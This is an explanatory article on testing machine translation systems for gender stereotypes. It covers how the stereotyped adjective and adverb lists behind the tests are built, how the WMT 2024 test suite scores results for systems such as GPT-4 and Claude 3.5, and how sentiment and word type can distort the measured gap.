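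Microsoft's and Google's figures are less reliable than DeepL's. The percentages leave out translations that Troles and Schmid classed as wrong or inconclusive. With feminine adjectives, these were about 4% of the total for both Microsoft and Google, but with masculine adjectives they were 19% for Microsoft and 14% for Google, so the remaining sentences may not be typical. DeepL's share stayed between 2% and 3% in all three conditions, which is too small for the missing translations to explain much of its result.

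Troles and Schmid don't know why the masculine adjectives had this effect. One possible explanation is that writers use more adjectives for women than for men. In the Wattpad stories, Fast and colleagues found about 12 adjectives for every 100 actions by female characters and about 9 for every 100 by male characters. If the training texts of translation systems show a similar difference, any adjective would be weak evidence that the person it describes is a woman. This is only a guess, since we don't know what the three companies trained their systems on, and amateur fiction may not resemble it.

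The labels still had some effect. DeepL produced 4.9 percentage points more feminine nouns with feminine adjectives than with masculine adjectives, compared with 3.2 points for Microsoft and 2.2 for Google. This comparison measures the stereotype's effect more fairly than comparing with the original sentences, because both conditions include an adjective. For Google, most of the 6.9-point rise with feminine adjectives also occurred with masculine ones.

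Even this comparison can't show whether the masculine adjectives pulled DeepL towards masculine nouns. Perhaps any adjective raises DeepL's share of feminine nouns to 47%, and the masculine ones bring it back down to 44.6%. Or perhaps any adjective raises it to 44.6%, and the masculine ones have no further effect. Telling these apart would require a third set, made up of neutral adjectives, which WiBeMT doesn't have.

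The researchers also tested verbs, ranked in the same way. They chose 21 feminine verbs, including "giggle", "gossip" and "shriek", and 21 masculine ones, including "swagger", "boast" and "brawl". They put each verb in a sentence with no pronoun, such as "The X boasts about the new car", and replaced X with each of 99 occupations. DeepL used a feminine noun in 11.9% of the sentences with feminine verbs and 6.6% of those with masculine verbs. For Google, the figures were 6.0% and 5.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

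The verbs could make little difference when the occupation was masculine or neutral, because fewer than 2% of those translations were feminine in any of the three systems. A weak result in such a test may therefore come from the strong masculine default rather than from bad labels. The same problem would arise with adverbs in any system that almost always uses the masculine.

### What this means for "pretty" and "handsome"

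WiBeMT casts doubt on an experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, who added "pretty" before every female character in WinoMT and "handsome" before every male one. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. Stanovsky and colleagues took this as a sign that "pretty" makes a feminine translation more likely.

Stanovsky and colleagues' experiment can't separate the meaning of "pretty" from the presence of an adjective. A system that wrongly uses masculine nouns for women will improve if adding any adjective makes it use more feminine nouns. Troles and Schmid therefore think it very likely that adding the same adjective to every sentence, whether "handsome" or "pretty", would also have raised accuracy. Stanovsky and colleagues would have needed to try "handsome" before women and "pretty" before men to find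 out.

The original interpretation could still be right. Troles and Schmid translated into German, which was not one of the three languages in the "pretty" experiment, and neither "pretty" nor "handsome" is on their lists. Feminine adjectives also raised accuracy for women more than masculine ones did, so "pretty" probably has some effect of its own. But the ten-point improvement in Spanish doesn't measure the size of that effect.

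### "Suave" and "suavely"

Dawkins and colleagues give no source for the 29 adverbs in their 2024 suite. They cite WiBeMT only as evidence that stereotypes can affect a translation even when the text makes the gender clear. "Suave" and "grizzled" are both among WiBeMT's ten masculine adjectives, and the suite includes an example about a "grizzled judge". Neither word is especially common, so some of the vocabulary may well have come from WiBeMT or from a source that both teams used.

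WiBeMT can't account for all of the word choices. Its feminine list doesn't include "gentle", nor does it include "prudish" and "chaste", which describe secretaries in the suite's examples. Dawkins and colleagues most likely chose the adverbs largely by their own judgement, with earlier lists in mind.

Judgement is easier to defend when the list-makers write down the belief behind each label. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* presents GEST, a test for English and nine Slavic languages. Its makers consulted gender experts to define 16 stereotypes, two of which form the title. Readers can dispute whether "women are beautiful" is a real stereotype and whether the test sentences express it. This is harder to do with a bare masculine label on "suavely", which might rest on a belief that men are charming, a belief that they are smooth talkers, or just the word's frequent use for men in novels.

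If the label for "suavely" did come from the adjective, it assumes that the two words have the same gender association, because Troles and Schmid scored "suave" and not "suavely". Adding *-ly* works for only about half of the WiBeMT adjectives. "Sassily", "vivaciously", "affably" and "arrogantly" can all describe how somebody speaks, but "blonde", "married" and "grizzled" have no usable adverb. "Eminently" exists but usually means "very", as in "eminently sensible", so it has lost the association with distinguished men that presumably gave "eminent" its score. An adverb also has its own vector, based on the sentences in which it appears, which may differ from the adjective's.

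### Comparing adverbs with other adverbs

Adverbs as a class lean masculine in word vectors, which is another problem for anyone who scores them directly from those vectors. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured the gender associations of about 40,000 English words in 12 language models, from older sets of word vectors to a recent model from OpenAI. In each model, they averaged the differences within five word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", to get a direction from female to male, and measured how far each word pointed along it. To combine models with different scales, they converted the scores to standard deviations from the average word.

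The comparison between word classes excluded words for people and words that are gendered by definition. The 2,622 adverbs averaged 0.22 standard deviations on the male side, and verbs averaged 0.18 on the same side. Nouns for physical things averaged 0.12 on the female side. The difference between adverbs and these nouns was 0.33 standard deviations after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.47). Adjectives did not lean male.

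Suppose that a list-maker finds an adverb with a score of 0.10 on the male side. Compared with all words, it looks slightly masculine. But the average adverb is at 0.22, so this one is slightly feminine for an adverb. A more suitable score compares the adverb with its own class:

adjusted score = (adverb's score − average score of adverbs) / standard deviation of adverbs

Averaging only manner adverbs would be better still, since adverbs also include words like "annually" that cannot describe how somebody speaks. The same problem affects any comparison between "suave" and "suavely". If the adverb scores as more masculine than the adjective, part of the difference may come from the word class.

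A shift of a third of a standard deviation won't change the label of a strongly gendered word. It matters mostly for adverbs near the middle, where the neutral ones are chosen. Someone who chooses neutral adverbs because they are close to zero on the general scale will tend to pick words that are more feminine than the average adverb.

Guilbeault and Desikan's main finding is that abstract words are more associated with men and concrete words with women. They used existing human ratings of words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Adverbs averaged 2.04, verbs 2.91 and nouns for physical things 4.34. Abstractness can't fully explain why adverbs lean male, because adjectives are also abstract but don't lean male.

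The pattern also appears among words about communication. "Whisper", "singing" and "crying" are concrete and lean female, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" are abstract and lean male. An adverb list could easily repeat this difference, with feminine adverbs that describe a sound ("softly", "breathlessly") and masculine ones that describe an attitude ("defiantly", "frankly"). A system might then react to abstractness as well as to the stereotype. The effect is probably small, since the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness for single words was only −0.085. Still, concreteness ratings already exist for about 40,000 words, so the two groups are easy to balance.

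### Checks for a new adverb list

No single source is good enough to label adverbs without further checks. These are the ones that a new list should pass before anybody uses it to test a system:

1. Every adverb sounds natural after "I said" and has the meaning on which its label depends. "Eminently" would fail.
2. No adverb states a gender. "Manfully" and "girlishly" would fail.
3. Readers agree with the label when they see the adverb itself in a sentence. They could read "'I think I'm courageous,' I said gently" and choose between a man, a woman and no preference.
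4. The adverb's score from word vectors or fiction, compared with other manner adverbs, points in the same direction as the readers' answers.
5. The masculine and feminine adverbs are about equally common, equally abstract and equally favourable.
6. The list includes neutral adverbs that pass the same checks, with readers showing no clear preference for a man or a woman.

The readers' check is the most important because only it directly measures whether the adverb makes people think of a man or a woman. The readers should include people other than students, and the list-maker should decide in advance how much agreement to require. It also helps to report men's and women's answers separately. In one experiment in *Implicit Self-Concept and Evaluative Implicit Gender Stereotypes*, Rudman, Greenwald and McGhee found that only men associated men with strength. The difference between the sexes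 was much smaller when the researchers used strong and weak words that were equally favourable, such as "mighty" and "gentle". Men and women may therefore disagree about a label partly because of how pleasant the word is.

The neutral adverbs are included because of the surprising result in WiBeMT. The 2024 suite compares masculine and feminine adverbs with each other and with sentences that have no adverb, but it has no neutral adverbs. If both kinds of adverb shifted a system's output in the same direction, the suite couldn't show how much of the shift came from having any adverb at all. With a neutral group, a masculine adverb acts as labelled if it leads to more masculine forms than the neutral adverbs do, and a feminine adverb does if it leads to fewer.

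A trial run on a translation system can reveal practical problems, such as adverbs that the system mistranslates, but it shouldn't be used to choose which adverbs stay on the list. If the list-maker drops every adverb that doesn't affect the system's output, the remaining ones will show a strong effect whether or not the system generally follows stereotypes. An adverb that readers find clearly feminine belongs on the list even if it has no effect on a particular system, because some systems may be less biased than others and the test has to be able to show that.

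## Building the test sentences and scoring the output

Dawkins and colleagues built their test suite for the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where organisers collect translations of the same texts from many systems. The suite has 6,686 short English passages containing 17,966 adjectives to score. Twenty-one systems translated it into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic, though not all covered all three. The systems included dedicated translation systems, general language models such as GPT-4, and commercial services that the organisers anonymised under names like ONLINE-W.

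### One speaker and one adverb

The simplest sentences follow the pattern "I think I'm [adjective]," I said [adverb]. Each of 130 adjectives appears once without an adverb, three times with a masculine adverb and three times with a feminine one, for a total of 910 sentences. The masculine adverbs include "brusquely" and "debonairly", and the feminine ones include "demurely".

All 910 sentences are ambiguous. Each adjective appears with both kinds of adverb, so a difference between the two kinds can't come from the choice of adjectives. The published proportions also leave out adjectives that carry a gender stereotype themselves, and balance the rest for sentiment and type.

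### Two characters

The character sentences use 22 pairs of descriptions, such as "the pretty nurse" and "the strong doctor". Both words in a description have the same gender label, so the results can't show which word a system reacted to. A typical passage is "The pretty nurse smiled. 'I think I'm brave,' she said to the strong doctor."

Changing one or two small words turns this into a different test:

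- With "I'm" and "she", the case is determined and pro-stereotypical.
- With "I'm" and "he", it is determined and anti-stereotypical. "Brave" has to be masculine even if a reader doubts that "he" is the nurse, because "I" is whoever is speaking.
- With "I'm" and "they", it is ambiguous.
- With "you're", the adjective describes the doctor, whose gender the text never gives, so the case is ambiguous whichever pronoun follows.

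Each of the 22 pairs appears in two orders, with "I'm" or "you're", three pronouns and four adjectives, which makes 1,056 passages (22 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4). Only 352 of these are determined. In another 880 passages, both characters speak and each describes both of them, which adds 3,520 ambiguous adjectives. The results for ambiguous characters are therefore based on up to 4,224 adjectives, compared with at most 352 for the accuracy figures.

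The other 3,840 passages contain no stereotype cues. They are dialogues between people such as "the man", "the woman" and "I". Some systems tend to give the two people in a conversation opposite genders, which complicates the character results. When Cohere's language model Command R+ translated into Spanish, it gave a person of unknown gender a feminine adjective 76% of the time when that person was talking to a man and 43% when talking to a woman.

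Each character passage pairs a masculine description with a feminine one. A system that tends to give two characters opposite genders could make the nurse a woman and then make the doctor a man for that reason alone. The adverb sentences avoid this problem because each has only one person.

### From a translated word to a gender

The researchers extracted each translated adjective and looked it up in online dictionaries of the target language. Dictionaries handle irregular words better than a program that classifies words by their endings. Spanish *rosa* ("pink"), for example, has the same form for men and women, so it counts as neutral, but a program might classify it as feminine because it ends in *-a*.

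If no dictionary had the word, the researchers classified it by its ending. For example, one Icelandic translation contained *víktur*, which isn't a real word but probably comes from "victorious". They counted it as masculine because its ending is clearly masculine. The analysis leaves out words that neither step could classify. The researchers describe these as a small portion of the total, so they probably matter little.

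Other tests have more unclassified words and treat them differently. The standard scoring program for WinoMT counts a translation as an error whenever it can't detect a gender. Manna and colleagues found that this happened in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations into Italian. The model's accuracy was 58.6% under that rule and would have been 67% with those cases left out. Neither rule is always right, because some of these translations omit the person, which is bad but doesn't misgender anybody, and others use a correct form that the program failed to recognise. A test should therefore report the share of unclassified words next to the score.

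### Working out one score

For the adverb sentences, the score uses only the masculine (M) and feminine (F) translations:

masculine share = M / (M + F)

gap = masculine share after masculine adverbs − masculine share after feminine adverbs

CUNI-MH, a system from Charles University in Prague, used masculine forms in 62.1% of its gendered Czech translations after masculine adverbs and in 5.0% after feminine ones. The gap is 62.1 − 5.0 = 57.1 percentage points, the largest for any system in any of the three languages. The table compares it with other systems that translated into Czech. (The gaps were calculated before rounding.)

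| System | Masculine share after masculine adverbs (%) | Masculine share after feminine adverbs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH | 62.1 | 5.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2 | 62.7 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100.0 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| ONLINE-A | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA-NeMo | 68.2 | 68.9 | −0.7 |
| ONLINE-G | 96.1 | 96.8 | −0.7 |

The gap was larger than ten points for 14 of the 20 systems in Czech, 8 of 14 in Icelandic and 6 of 16 in Spanish. The published tables give no margins of error. For a system like NVIDIA-NeMo, with roughly 330 gendered translations in each condition, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of about seven points in either direction, so a gap near zero does not rule out a small real effect.

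The gap also doesn't show which adverbs were responsible. Working that out requires the masculine share without any adverb, which the 2024 paper gives as 29.7% for CUNI-MH. That figure looks wrong. In a 2025 follow-up, Dawkins and colleagues recounted the translations, including the neutral ones. Without an adverb, 5% of CUNI-MH's translations were masculine and 76% feminine, which makes the masculine share 5/81, or about 6%. The 29.7% seems to be an average over all seven conditions, since (3 × 62.1 + 6.2 + 3 × 5.0) / 7 = 29.6.

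CUNI-MH and ONLINE-W have similar gaps (57.1 and 49.7 points), but different adverbs produced them. CUNI-MH used feminine forms almost every time there was no adverb, so feminine adverbs could hardly change its output, and masculine adverbs produced nearly the whole gap. In Czech, ONLINE-W reacted mostly to feminine adverbs. Its masculine share was about 56% without an adverb, 61% after masculine adverbs and 12% after feminine ones.

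### When a system has no room to move

NVIDIA-NeMo and ONLINE-G both have a gap of −0.7 points in Czech, but the result is much stronger evidence about how adverbs influence NVIDIA-NeMo. That system used masculine forms 68% of the time, so its share could easily have risen or fallen. ONLINE-G used them at least 96% of the time whatever the adverb, so its feminine share was close to zero and an adverb would need a strong influence to raise it noticeably. A measurement near its lowest possible value can hide real differences, which is known as a floor effect.

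Translation systems typically calculate a probability for each possible word and then write one of the most probable. Suppose a system gives the feminine form a probability of 1% after a masculine adverb and 20% after a feminine one. The adverb has made the feminine form twenty times as probable, but if the system always writes the most probable word, the output is masculine both times. Another system might react much less, going from 45% to 55%, but its output would switch from masculine to feminine. Researchers who can see the probabilities can measure the change directly, but commercial services usually provide only the finished translation.

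GPT-4's results in the three languages fit this explanation. In Spanish, its masculine share was 100.0% after masculine adverbs and 97.7% after feminine ones, a gap of 2.3 points. The gap was 11.6 points in Czech and 35.2 in Icelandic, where the share fell from 63.9% to 28.6%. GPT-4 may rely more on stereotypes in Icelandic, but Icelandic is also the only one of the three languages in which it didn't use masculine forms nearly all the time.

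Comparing odds, meaning the number of feminine forms divided by the number of masculine ones, partly corrects for this. Replacing masculine adverbs with feminine ones multiplied CUNI-MH's odds of a feminine form in Czech by 31 and Claude 3.5's by 77. By this measure Claude 3.5 is the more sensitive system, which reverses the order in the table. But Claude 3.5's ratio of 77 is very unstable, because only 0.8% of its gendered forms after masculine adverbs were feminine, or about one in 130. Two in 130 would have cut the ratio to 38. GPT-4 has no finite ratio because it produced no feminine forms after masculine adverbs.

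### When the text gives the gender

Determined cases largely avoid the floor effect because half of them have a feminine pronoun, so any competent system has to produce some feminine forms. The next table shows some of the Spanish results for the character sentences. Among characters whose gender the text leaves open, the gap is the masculine share for those with masculine descriptions minus the masculine share for those with feminine descriptions.

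| System | Gap in ambiguous cases (points) | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical (%) | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 39.1 | 100.0 | 74.3 |
| Command R+ | 39.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 30.2 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4 | 27.4 | 99.0 | 52.8 |
| ONLINE-W | 12.1 | 98.5 | 41.4 |
| ONLINE-G | −1.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

The description influenced the guesses of Unbabel-Tower70B, a language model adapted for translation, when there was no other cue to gender. When a pronoun gave the gender, the model almost always followed the pronoun. Its loss of 2.4 points may be due to chance. Removing the neutral translations leaves only about 110 adjectives in each set, so the difference is two or three words.

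ONLINE-W did much worse. When the pronoun and the description conflicted, it followed the description more often than the pronoun, so its accuracy was below chance. Yet its gap in the ambiguous cases was only 12.1 points, because it used masculine forms for 94% of the characters with masculine descriptions and 82% of those with feminine ones. Judged on the ambiguous sentences alone, ONLINE-W would be in the less stereotyped half of the 16 Spanish systems. Across those 16, the gap in ambiguous cases and the loss of accuracy correlate at only about 0.3, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

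The stereotyped descriptions are by far the most likely cause of the drop to 41% or 53% accuracy, rather than trouble following a dialogue. In the suite's dialogues without such descriptions, where the text gave only one speaker's gender, ONLINE-W was 91% accurate in Spanish and GPT-4 was 99% accurate, though those passages are built a little differently.

The 2024 paper doesn't split the accuracy by gender, but the counts in the 2025 follow-up give a good idea of who was affected. Half the speakers in the determined character sentences are women. ONLINE-W's Spanish translations of these sentences were 39% masculine and 24% feminine, and GPT-4's were 44% masculine and 18% feminine, so both must have translated more women as men than men as women. Unbabel-Tower70B's translations were 30% masculine and 31% feminine.

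These results depend on the language as well as the system. In Czech, ONLINE-W was 100.0% accurate on pro-stereotypical items and 98.9% accurate on anti-stereotypical ones, although its gap in ambiguous cases was 37.3 points, three times the Spanish figure. ONLINE-G and Llama 3 70B look alike in the Czech adverb test but differ in the determined cases. ONLINE-G was 100.0% accurate on both sets, so it was probably ignoring the cues. Llama 3 70B had an adverb gap of only 5.8 points, but its accuracy fell from 100.0% on pro-stereotypical items to 64.0% on anti-stereotypical ones.

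Manna and colleagues use a stricter score that could be added to a suite like this one. They pair sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and give credit only if the system gets both right. A system that makes every librarian a woman gets about half the librarians right under ordinary scoring but earns no credit under the stricter score. TowerInstruct's ordinary accuracy was 58.6%, but it got both versions right in only 36.7% of the pairs. For Llama 2, the figures were 48.9% and 13.1%. The stricter score shows how often a system changes its answer when the pronoun changes, which is what a determined case is supposed to test.

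### Leaving out neutral translations

The 2024 scores ignore every translation that avoids a choice of gender. This makes the effect of a stereotype look larger than it is as a share of all the translations. If a proportion *N* of the translations is neutral in both conditions, then

gap among all translations = (1 − *N*) × gap among gendered translations

About 17% of Claude 3.5's Czech translations were neutral, so its adverb gap of 36.6 points should shrink to about 30. In the follow-up's counts, 78% of all its translations were masculine after masculine adverbs and 48% after feminine ones, which is exactly 30 points. CUNI-MH's gap of 57.1 points becomes 39. Spanish gaps shrink more because Spanish has more neutral translations. ONLINE-W's Spanish adverb gap was 41.5 points among gendered translations but 23 among all of them. (The formula predicts 27 in that case, but the follow-up also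 included adjectives that the 2024 scores had left out.)

Leaving out the neutral translations doesn't create the gap, though. Stereotyped adverbs mostly moved translations between masculine and feminine and barely changed the neutral share. For ONLINE-W in Spanish, that share was 36% with masculine adverbs, feminine adverbs or none. Dawkins and colleagues infer that systems choose the adjective first and its gender second. The counts fit that explanation but can't establish the order of the choices.

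The more serious problem is that the gap doesn't reward a system for avoiding a guess. A system might translate 90 of every 100 ambiguous sentences neutrally and the other ten as masculine, eight after masculine adverbs and two after feminine ones. Its gap would be 60 points, worse than CUNI-MH's, although it guessed a gender in only a tenth of its translations.

When the speaker in a character sentence was "he" or "she", 22% of Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations were neutral. With "they", the share rose to 40%, mainly because the model wrote both gender endings, for example by adding "(ur)" to an adjective. No other system tested in Icelandic had a higher neutral share with "they". But the 2024 analysis discarded neutral translations before scoring, and Claude 3.5 had the largest gap for ambiguous characters of all 14 Icelandic systems, at 42.9 points.

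Dawkins and colleagues found that "they" clearly increased neutral translations in only five of 46 combinations of system and language, none of which involved Spanish. Most systems instead produced more masculine translations. In ONLINE-B's Czech translations, replacing "he" and "she" with "they" raised the masculine share from 41% to 76% and cut the feminine share from 41% to 2%.

A high neutral share isn't always a good sign either. The label covers five kinds of output:

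- an adjective with one form for everybody, such as Spanish *fuerte* ("strong")
- a neuter form, in Czech or Icelandic
- a different construction, such as Czech *nemám smysl* for "nonsensical"
- the English word, left untranslated
- an adjective with both endings, such as Spanish *musculos(o/a)*

In dialogues that gave everyone's gender, 12% of the Icelandic adjectives from Aya23, another Cohere model, were neuter, a form Icelandic doesn't normally use for people. ONLINE-G left 9% of the adjectives in English. Both results look more like weak Icelandic than gender-inclusive translation. Reports would be more informative if they gave the masculine, feminine and neutral shares for each condition and listed the kinds of neutral output separately.

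All these scores describe systems from 2024, because the follow-up reused the original translations. The follow-up also tried a few examples on newer systems. Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT gave masculine forms when simply told to translate, and offered neutral wording only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. Hackenbuchner and colleagues also found that asking for alternatives produced more varied and more neutral translations. A test score may therefore depend on the wording of the request as well as the model.

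Even a full count of masculine, feminine and neutral forms can miss a stereotype that changes the meaning of a word. Dawkins and colleagues saw "thick" translated as "dumb" for men and "fat" for women, and "modest" as "humble" for men and "covered" for women. If both translations are gender-neutral in form, the count shows no difference between them.

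## How sentiment and adjective type get mixed up with stereotype

The adverb gap compares a system's translations after words from two lists, so any difference between the lists besides stereotype can contribute to it. In an invented example, a translation system ignores stereotypes but uses feminine forms 40% of the time after positive adverbs and 20% of the time after negative ones. A researcher tests it with ten feminine adverbs, eight of them positive, and ten masculine adverbs, three of them positive.

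| | Feminine adverbs | Masculine adverbs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 3 |
| Negative | 2 | 7 |
| Share of feminine forms | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% | 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26% |

The researcher finds a gap of ten points in the direction that the stereotype predicts, although the system has no stereotype. The false effect is the product of two differences:

false gap = difference in the lists' share of positive words × difference in the system's response

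Here that is (0.8 − 0.3) × (40 − 20) = 10 points. The false gap would be zero if the lists had equal shares of positive words or if the system didn't react to sentiment. Some systems might instead favour feminine forms after negative words. The false gap would then be −10 points, which would cancel a real stereotype effect of the same size and make a biased system look fair.

The design of the 2024 suite rules out the adjectives as a source of the gap, but the sentiment of the adverbs could still contribute to it. Dawkins and colleagues labelled their 350 adjectives for sentiment and type, but their analysis includes only a gender label for the adverbs. In their examples, the feminine "gently" is pleasant and the masculine "brusquely" is not, which mixes gender with sentiment. But "suavely" and "debonairly" are masculine and fairly flattering, so their lists may be less lopsided than the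 invented ones.

### Good character and good looks

An unbalanced list matters only if sentiment affects the output of real systems. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues found that it affected Google Translate's output, and that the direction of the effect depended on the type of adjective. They put 321 adjectives, 256 for character and 65 for appearance, into the sentence "I am [adjective]" and translated the sentences into Icelandic in March 2020, March 2021 and October 2021.

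Positive character words such as "strong" and "clever" leaned masculine, while negative ones such as "weak" and "stupid" leaned feminine. Appearance words showed the opposite pattern, with "pretty" and "gorgeous" leaning feminine and "ugly" leaning masculine. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues connect this with the idea that society values women for their looks and men for qualities like intelligence and leadership.

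The pattern for character was strongest in March 2020, when 60% of the words that came out masculine were positive and 60% of the words that came out feminine were negative. These figures give the share of positive or negative words within each gender, not the chance that a positive word becomes masculine. For example, if 150 character words came out masculine and 50 feminine, with no neutral words among them, the masculine group would contain 90 positive and 60 negative words, and the feminine group 20 positive and 30 negative ones. The system would then have used the masculine for 82% of the positive words and 67% of the negative ones, which is a clear difference, although most of the negative words would be masculine too.

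The researchers brainstormed and classified the adjectives in their own lab. Some choices are odd. "Brawny" and "robust" are in the character list, and "elderly" and "tough" are in both lists. "Lesbian" counts as a character word, although translating "I am lesbian" with a feminine form is correct and doesn't show stereotyping. The appearance list even includes "masculine" and "feminine". A few such words can't explain a pattern across 256 adjectives, but they matter more among 65. Dividing those 65 by gender and by positive, negative or neutral meaning leaves an average of 11 per group, so a handful of changed translations could noticeably alter the result. The appearance pattern almost disappeared in March 2021, then returned in a weaker form in October.

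On the last date, the researchers also tested Vélþýðing.is, a system built for Icelandic. Its masculine and feminine character words had about the same mix of positive and negative meanings. Its appearance words differed in the same direction as Google's, but only slightly. The results are therefore reasonably good evidence of the pattern in Google Translate in 2020 and 2021, but weak evidence of it in translation systems in general.

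### How opposite patterns cancel out

When sentiment has opposite effects for character and appearance adjectives, averaging over both types can hide those effects. In the invented figures below, each of the four combinations of sentiment and adjective type contains the same number of adjectives.

| Share of feminine forms (%) | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 20 | 40 | 30 |
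| Appearance | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A positive word is twice as likely to be feminine when it describes appearance as when it describes character. Comparing only positive with negative words, or only character with appearance words, hides this difference because each group is 30% feminine. Someone who made only the first comparison would wrongly conclude that the system ignored sentiment.

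The averages also depend on the proportion of each adjective type in the list. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues had about four character words for every appearance word. With that ratio, the averages would be 24% for positive words and 36% for negative ones. This 12-point difference is smaller than the 20-point difference among character words, and it hides the opposite pattern among appearance words.

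This may be why sentiment appears to have a weak effect in the 2024 suite. Dawkins and colleagues estimated the effects of an adjective's sentiment and type separately, for the three systems in each language that reacted most to adverbs. In five of the six Spanish and Czech analyses, the odds of a feminine form were 1.7 to 2.8 times as high for appearance adjectives as for character adjectives. None of the three Icelandic analyses found a clear effect of type. Negative sentiment lowered the odds of a feminine form by 36% to 39% in one analysis for each language and made no clear difference in the other six. Each analysis gives a single estimate for sentiment across both types of adjective, so it can't show whether negative words about appearance and negative words about character have different effects.

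The direction of the effect is also inconsistent. Where sentiment had an effect in the 2024 suite, negative words took masculine forms more often. Google Translate showed the same tendency in the 2018 study, choosing "she" for kind people and "he" for cruel ones, but Google's Icelandic output showed the opposite pattern for character words. A researcher therefore can't correct for sentiment by assuming that every system prefers feminine forms for pleasant words.

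*The GenderQueer Test Suite* (Friðriksdóttir, 2024) provides some evidence from determined cases. The suite tested 17 systems on short English texts that state each person's gender and describe them with adjectives, such as one in which a woman mentions that her male friends are tall. Most of the feminine adjectives that the systems translated correctly into Icelandic were positive, while most of the correct masculine ones were negative or neutral. Friðriksdóttir thinks this might indicate a gender bias. But like Google's 60%, these are shares of the words that ended up in each group. If most adjectives about women in the suite were positive, most of the correct ones would be positive too. Accuracy for positive and negative adjectives about each gender would be more informative.

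Sentiment can't explain every gender difference in translation. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson (2024), in *Gendered Grammar or Ingrained Bias?*, describe earlier Icelandic translations in which "I am good at cleaning" was translated in the feminine and "I am good at building houses" in the masculine. Both sentences praise the speaker with the same adjective, so the difference must come from the activity.

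### Pleasant words for women and pleasant words for men

This kind of mixing is common in ordinary writing, where both list-makers and translation systems get their associations. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, using text from 3.5 million digitised books. A program had already analysed the grammar of each sentence, which gave them about 37 million cases of an adjective attached to a noun for a man or a woman, such as "king" or "waitress".

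A simple count would show that "beautiful" is more common with women. The researchers wanted to know how gender and sentiment together affect the choice of adjective, so they built a statistical model with three parts:

p(adjective, noun, sentiment) = p(noun) × p(sentiment | noun) × p(adjective | sentiment, noun)

The vertical bar means "given". In this model, a writer picks a noun, say "duchess", then decides whether to describe her positively, negatively or neutrally, and then picks an adjective that fits both choices. The last step starts from how common the adjective is in general and adjusts this for the noun's gender, whether it is singular or plural, and the particular noun. The adjustments are on a logarithmic scale, so adding 0.69 doubles an adjective's weight. Each adjective has separate adjustments for each sentiment, and the size of its gender adjustment determines how high it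 ranks as, for example, a positive word for women.

Adjusting for the particular noun is meant to keep words that often accompany one noun from being mistaken for words associated with a whole gender. It doesn't work perfectly. "Grand" ranks high among the positive words for both men and women, probably because of the phrases "grand duke" and "grand duchess."

The books don't come with sentiment labels, so the model adds up the probabilities for all three sentiments. A dictionary of rated words helps keep the model's three categories close to the usual meaning of sentiment. Without it, they could have represented something else, such as three kinds of book.

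The most distinctive positive words for women included "beautiful", "lovely", "chaste" and "gorgeous". For men they included "righteous", "rational", "brave" and "honorable". Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 most distinctive adjectives for each combination of gender and sentiment and sorted them by meaning. The words for women concerned the body and emotions significantly more often than the words for men did.

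The overall balance of positive and negative adjectives did not differ significantly between men and women. The researchers checked this with a simpler version of the model that ignored sentiment while finding each gender's 200 most distinctive adjectives. For men, 34% of these were positive, 30% negative and 36% neutral. The only significant difference was that men's adjectives were more often neutral, so women's were more often positive or negative, without a clear lean towards either.

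The rankings match people's beliefs moderately well. They correlated at 0.59 with the gender labels of the 63 adjectives on which 1970s students agreed most, and at 0.33 with later ratings of all 300 words in the Adjective Check List. The match can't be perfect, because people judge a word like "effeminate" to be very feminine, but in the books it describes only men. The study combines books from many periods and genres, so some of its vocabulary is old-fashioned, and a current novel might give different results.

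Balancing the sentiment of a test's adjectives does not balance their type. If a test-maker takes ten positive feminine adjectives and ten positive masculine ones from the top of these rankings, the feminine words will be largely about looks and the masculine ones about conduct.

Negative words also differ in whether they criticise a person or describe misfortune. The negative words for women include both kinds, with "nagging" and "shrewish" as criticism and "battered" and "heartbroken" as misfortune. So do those for men, with "brutal" and "lawless" as criticism and "wounded" as misfortune. An adverb list could have equal numbers of negative words for each gender and still pair feminine adverbs of distress, such as "tearfully", with masculine adverbs of aggression, such as "savagely". A system might well react differently to distress and aggression.

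### Favourable and unfavourable occupations

Language systems can treat some jobs as better than others, even though occupation titles seem neutral. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, tested this with sentiment analysis systems, which estimate the probability that a text is positive. They wrote 800 sentences like "This girl is a nurse", combining 20 pairs of male and female nouns with 20 occupations. None is meant to express an opinion.

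The researchers trained three systems on film reviews. The most capable was BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large collection of other texts. On average, BERT gave sentences about scientists a 99% chance of being positive and sentences about truck drivers a 34% chance. Its scores also tended to be higher for better-paid jobs, although they call that comparison rough.

Gender doesn't explain why truck drivers scored low and scientists scored high, because men are the majority in both jobs. Clerks and tailors were also near the bottom, so this looks more like a ranking by social status. A list of masculine occupations could therefore be favourable or unfavourable depending on whether it contained more scientists or more drivers. Some scores had nothing to do with society. For example, the two simpler systems rated "secretary" highly because the training data included good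 reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*.

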